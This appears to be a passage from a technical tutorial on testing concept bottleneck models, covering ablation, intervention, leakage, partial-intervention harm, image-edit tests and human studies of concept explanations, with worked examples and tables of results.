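To find out whether a model needs a concept, a researcher can remove it, refit the other weights and see how much worse the predictions get. For the photograph ratings, this gives:

| Concepts in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| "Sharp" and "detailed" | 0.094 |
| "Sharp" only | 0.090 |
| "Detailed" only | 0.040 |

Dropping "detailed" costs 0.004 and dropping "sharp" costs 0.054. For standardised scores and least-squares weights, the cost of dropping concept $j$ is

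$$w_j^2\,(1 - R_j^2),$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the concept's variance that the other concepts can predict. Here that share is 0.8² = 0.64 for both concepts, so "sharp" costs 0.39² × 0.36 = 0.054. A concept can have a large weight and still be nearly dispensable if the others almost determine it.

Dropping concepts one at a time can make important information look unnecessary. Suppose two concepts each correlate 0.5 with the target and 0.99 with each other. Dropping either one lowers the explained variance from 25.1% to 25.0%, but dropping both removes all of it. A test should therefore drop closely related concepts together, such as VisionReward's four questions about clarity.

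A researcher can also set a weight to zero without refitting the others. Removing "detailed" this way lowers the explained variance to 0.082 instead of 0.090, because the weight on "sharp" was fitted to work alongside it. Removing "sharp" makes the model do worse than predicting the average rating for every photograph. This test measures how much this particular model's predictions depended on a score, while refitting the other weights tests whether the score adds information that the other scores lack.

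Neither version can establish that the target depends on the concept, since dropping a suppressor also makes predictions worse.

### Changing a score by hand

In a linear model, changing a concept's score by hand must change the output by the weight times the change in the score. With a weight of 2.0, raising the score by 0.3 must raise the output by 0.6. This would be true even if the concept were a random string of letters, so the result can't be evidence that the weight is right about birds or photographs. The test can only detect a mismatch between the published weights and the running model. If the output rose by 0.4 instead, either the published weight would be wrong or the model would be computing something other than the published sum.

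*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents an intervention as a test of faithfulness. The model captions an image, then classifies the caption. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes with the most errors, added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each caption, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points.

A text classifier need not be linear, so arithmetic alone did not guarantee this rise. But the researchers used the correct class to choose each added concept, so the concept carried information about that class whether or not it was visible in the image. A classifier that had learned to link a meaningless word with each class could pass the same test.

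Interventions become informative when the new values are correct for the image, regardless of its class. If the weights suit the named concepts, replacing wrong scores with correct ones should improve predictions on average. If accuracy falls, the aggregator must have depended on something in the old scores other than the correct values. This tests whether the scores the aggregator receives represent the concepts they are named after. The test needs images with some wrong scores, since correcting scores that are already accurate can't improve predictions much.

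### A benchmark with a known rule

The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues makes the correct values and the true rule available. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". Let $n$ be how many of five features it has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Its score is

$$s = 6n + 8\,[\text{pointy feet}] - 3\,[\text{knees}] - 2\,[\text{elbows}] - 16.5,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 otherwise. The robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$, which is close to 0 or 1 for most robots. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept predictor detects knees no better than chance. Elbows affect the type but are missing from the concept list.

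With the rule's other seven concepts, perfect corrections brought the standard model to 92.0% accuracy, close to the maximum of about 93%. This maximum assumes that all combinations of parts are equally common. In that case, the type depends on the elbows for about 16% of robots, and a model without information about the elbows can classify at most 55% of those correctly.

The result is stronger evidence for the model's decisions than for its exact weights. Suppose a model replaces the unseen elbows with their average effect. Changing its weight on knees from −3 to −6 wouldn't change its decision on any robot, so accuracy after corrections would be the same with either weight. Since the rule is known, researchers can compare the learned weights with the true ones directly. They should compare the ratios between weights, because fitting can scale all the weights up or down together.

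The knee example also shows how a drop-one test can mislead. Forcing the knee weight to zero removed most of the benefit of corrections. But it raised accuracy on predicted scores, because the knee score was mostly noise. A developer who tested only on predicted scores would have removed a concept that the true rule uses.

### Separating the correction from the replacement

An intervention supplies a value for a concept and discards the model's soft score for it. To separate these two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues ran the same interventions with the model's own yes-or-no answers, obtained by thresholding its predicted probabilities at 0.5. These interventions don't change any of the answers, so any change in accuracy comes from discarding the soft score. The table shows the average change for the robots that interventions affected.

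| Concepts | Model's own answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Found by annotators, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

In the last two rows, replacing scores to match the model's own answers hurt performance about as much as replacing them to match the correct answers. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leakage. This is the most likely explanation, but the control doesn't show which information the replacement removed. In these models, the replacement sets a score to its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data, which also removes legitimate information about degree and may create combinations of scores that did not occur when the aggregator was trained.

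The researchers found a similar contrast on real images, using skin lesions and 25 of the CUB bird species.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Accuracy before | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Label-free method | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds | Annotators, for each photograph | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | Label-free method | 84.8% | 44.5% |

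The bird figures come from a single run, though the differences are large. The label-free bird model is far more accurate than the other, but its weights predict poorly when applied to the correct concept values.

The result of an intervention test also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly. With the rule's concepts, perfect answers raised the standard model's accuracy by 7.4 points on average. The expert's answers raised it by 2.6 points, but the language model's answers lowered it by 0.8. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, while the language model was right only half the time about knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the two results swapped as well. The corrector's average accuracy is therefore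 not enough to interpret the test.

### A model that bypasses its concepts

ECBM, an energy-based model in the benchmark, had almost no measured leakage. It scored 0.0017 for extra information about the label and 0.0000 for extra information about other concepts, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the standard model. Someone who relied on leakage measures would judge ECBM more trustworthy than the standard model.

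However, until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from its encoding of the image instead of from its concept scores. The scores can be free of extra information because the prediction doesn't use them. After an intervention, ECBM predicts from the concepts. With the rule's concepts, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% when a perfect oracle corrected at most one concept per robot, and rose to 91.0% only when the oracle corrected all of them.

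The leakage figures come from one training run, but the problem lies in ECBM's design. An explanation based on its concept scores would misdescribe how the model calculated its original prediction. A researcher should therefore check that the original prediction depends on the scores before measuring what the scores contain.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Skirzyński and colleagues could tell with at least 99% accuracy whether a robot had pointy feet from information inside the concept embedding model, even for foot types absent from training. But in three of four runs, pointy feet of these new types changed the model's output much less than familiar pointy feet did.

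### When correcting one concept makes things worse

People seldom correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, published in October, therefore studied what happens along the way. Let $R_S$ be the average loss after an oracle corrects the set of concepts $S$, and $R_\varnothing$ the loss before any correction. The harm is

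$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing .$$

A positive value means true information made the predictions worse. Endpoint harm is the value after correcting all listed concepts, and partial harm is the value after correcting only some of them.

Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can do harm even when two conditions are met arbitrarily closely: the unnamed residual holds the label information that the concepts lack, and information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. This result challenges Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that leakage is benign under those conditions.

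The counterexample has one listed concept $C$ and one missing attribute $U$, which are independent and each present half the time. The target is $C + bU$, with $b = 3$ here. The concept predictor's output $\hat C$ is wrong 5% of the time. The residual is 1 if $\hat C$ and $U$ differ and 0 if they match, so the model can recover $U$ from the residual and $\hat C$.

Suppose $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the target is 1, but the concept predictor wrongly predicts 0. This prediction matches $U$, so the residual is 0. The model recovers $U = 0$ and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the residual stays at 0. Because a residual of 0 means that $U$ matches the concept, the model computes $U = 1$ and outputs 4, an error of 3. Across all cases, the mean squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

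With an error rate of $p$, the harm is $(b^2 - 1)\,p$, which grows without limit as $b$ grows. But a larger $b$ also increases the target's variance, which is $(1 + b^2)/4$, so the harm divided by the variance is always below $4p$ in this example. The proof refutes the guarantee, but the example doesn't show that very few concept errors can cause large harm relative to the range of the model's target.

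The counterexample uses a non-linear second stage, but partial harm can also arise in a plain weighted sum with no residual. Suppose "yellow plumage" and "warm light" have weights of 1 and −1, and a colour cast makes both scores 0.2 too high. The errors cancel, so the output is correct. Correcting only the plumage score makes the output 0.2 too low, and correcting both scores restores it. The weights are correct for the true values, so partial harm alone doesn't show that the weights are wrong.

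To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a training penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss:

$$\text{average of } \max\big(0,\; L_{S \cup \{i\}} - L_S\big).$$

Here $L_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training uses randomly sampled sets and next concepts because there are too many combinations to try them all. The penalty can alter the residual and the second stage but not the concept scores.

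The first test used artificial data with five listed concepts, a linear second stage, and between two and fifteen relevant concepts missing from the list. Without a training loss for interventions, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the concepts did harm at some point. The harm at the end of the sequence was larger when the missing concepts mattered more to the label.

One experiment on CUB used hybrid models trained with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction. When training included no loss term for interventions, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful point. Adding the new penalty reduced that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

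The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss exceeds its starting value at any point, however slightly. The largest partial harm averaged only 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. But these are averages over many photographs, and a correction could do much more harm to the prediction for a particular bird.

### Editing the image

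None of the tests so far can establish that the attribute in the image sets the concept score. To test the whole chain from image to output, a researcher can change the attribute in the image, for example by repainting a bird's black wing white, and record every concept score and the output.

| Concept | Weight | Change in score | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
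| Black head | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The output falls by 1.5, and 1.2 of that comes through the "black wing" score. In a linear model without a side channel, the changes in contribution must add up to the change in output, so the changes in the scores are the informative part of the result. The "black head" score also fell, although the edit did not change the head, so that score depends partly on the wing. If the "black wing" score had stayed at its old value, the explanation would be wrong about the image even though the contributions still added up exactly.

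Skirzyński and colleagues describe a similar operation, which they call manipulation. If a model misses dots on a patient's skin, a user can enhance the dots in the image so that the model detects them. This may correct a prediction, but it would be a poor test, because a user who keeps editing until the score changes is bound to see a change.

The test is valid only if the researcher chooses the edit without looking at the model's scores. People who don't know the scores should agree that the named attribute changed and that the other listed attributes did not. The edited image should also resemble the images the model will be used on, since an odd patch of white paint could affect the network for reasons unrelated to wing colour.

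A control edit, in which the researcher uses the same software to repaint the wing its original black, helps with this last problem. If the control lowers the "black wing" score by 0.1, only about 0.5 of the original fall of 0.6 is due to the colour. She should also make white wings black, and repeat the test on many birds. Hiding a region, as in tests of locality, is easier but can't separate the effect of a wing's colour from that of its shape.

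It is much easier to change one concept and nothing else in a drawn image than in a photograph. A program that generates robots from lists of parts can draw the same robot in the same colours with and without antennae. For photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make versions with and without a concept and seeing how the prediction changes.

Editing an image can test which features of the input affect a model's prediction. It can also test whether those features affect the outcome being predicted, but only if the edit can change that outcome. For a reward model, the researcher can ask people to choose between the original picture and the edited one. If they prefer sharper versions and the reward rises too, that is direct evidence that the model tracks an effect of sharpness on preference. Editing a photograph doesn't change the bird's species, and editing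 an X-ray doesn't change the patient's knee, so those edits can test only the model.

### Testing explanations with people

An accurate explanation can still be of little use. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 people recruited online into groups that saw different kinds of explanation. In most groups, people ticked the concepts they saw in an image, and a weighted sum of the ticked concepts then gave each of four scenes a score. One group saw example images of each scene instead.

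| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per image | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene matched the classifier's prediction. The researchers used only images for which the collection's labels would always have given the right scene. The match rate is about 36 points below 100% because people's ticks differed from those labels, some of which may be wrong.

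The researchers recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of participants' preferences. Of the participants, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, so it doesn't suddenly fail at 32. Concept models with hundreds of nonzero weights exceed all of these numbers.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two later studies that tested concept models as advisers. In one, 12 people with expertise in dermatology judged skin lesions, and in the other, 104 people played blackjack. Access to concepts brought people's answers closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Agreement with a model is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is, particularly as the skin model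 was right on only 70% of the study's images.

Seven of the 12 experts changed concept scores, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's answer. The researchers classified nearly half of the changes as exploratory rather than as corrections of clear errors. The second stage was a small neural network, so users had to experiment to learn what a concept did. With a linear second stage, users could have seen the effect of each change in advance. Bogani and colleagues point out that the expert study had no group without concepts, so it can't isolate the effect of the concepts.

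Bogani and colleagues included such groups in their 2026 studies of emails and sparrows, and showed each participant ten predictions, two of them wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Concepts can therefore help people reject wrong predictions, although overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of support.

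Participants were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correct ones. For sparrow photographs, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are vaguer, they changed 22% and 9%. The researchers had chosen sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible and had checked the labels by hand, so ordinary photographs would probably give worse results.

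Asking people whether an explanation looks right gives much weaker evidence. In *Concepts from Representations*, volunteers rated explanations of correct predictions on whether they named visible features, described the image faithfully and had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. The volunteers could judge the first two by looking at the image. They could not observe what caused the prediction, so the third rating measures how plausible the explanation seemed. A more direct study would show people the weights, ask them to predict how the output will change when an attribute in the image changes, and compare their answers with what the model does.

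### What a failed test means

| Test | Question it answers | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on resampled data | Would similar data give similar weights? | The weight is weak evidence about the world but still describes the calculation |
| Drop a concept and refit | Does the concept add information that the others lack? | The other concepts can replace it, or its score is too inaccurate to help |
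| Change a score by hand | Does the model compute the published sum? | The published weights are wrong or incomplete |
| Supply correct concept values | Do the weights suit the named concepts? | The model may rely on leaked information, or on errors that cancel |
| Supply the model's own yes-or-no answers | Does the aggregator use more than those answers? | It relies on finer differences between scores, which may be leakage |
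| Edit the attribute in the image | Does the attribute set the score, and through it the output? | The explanation is wrong about the image |
| Ask people to choose between the original and edited images | Does the attribute affect preference? | The weight does not describe what people prefer |
| Give people the explanation for a task | Does it improve their decisions? | It may be accurate, but it does not help in that form |
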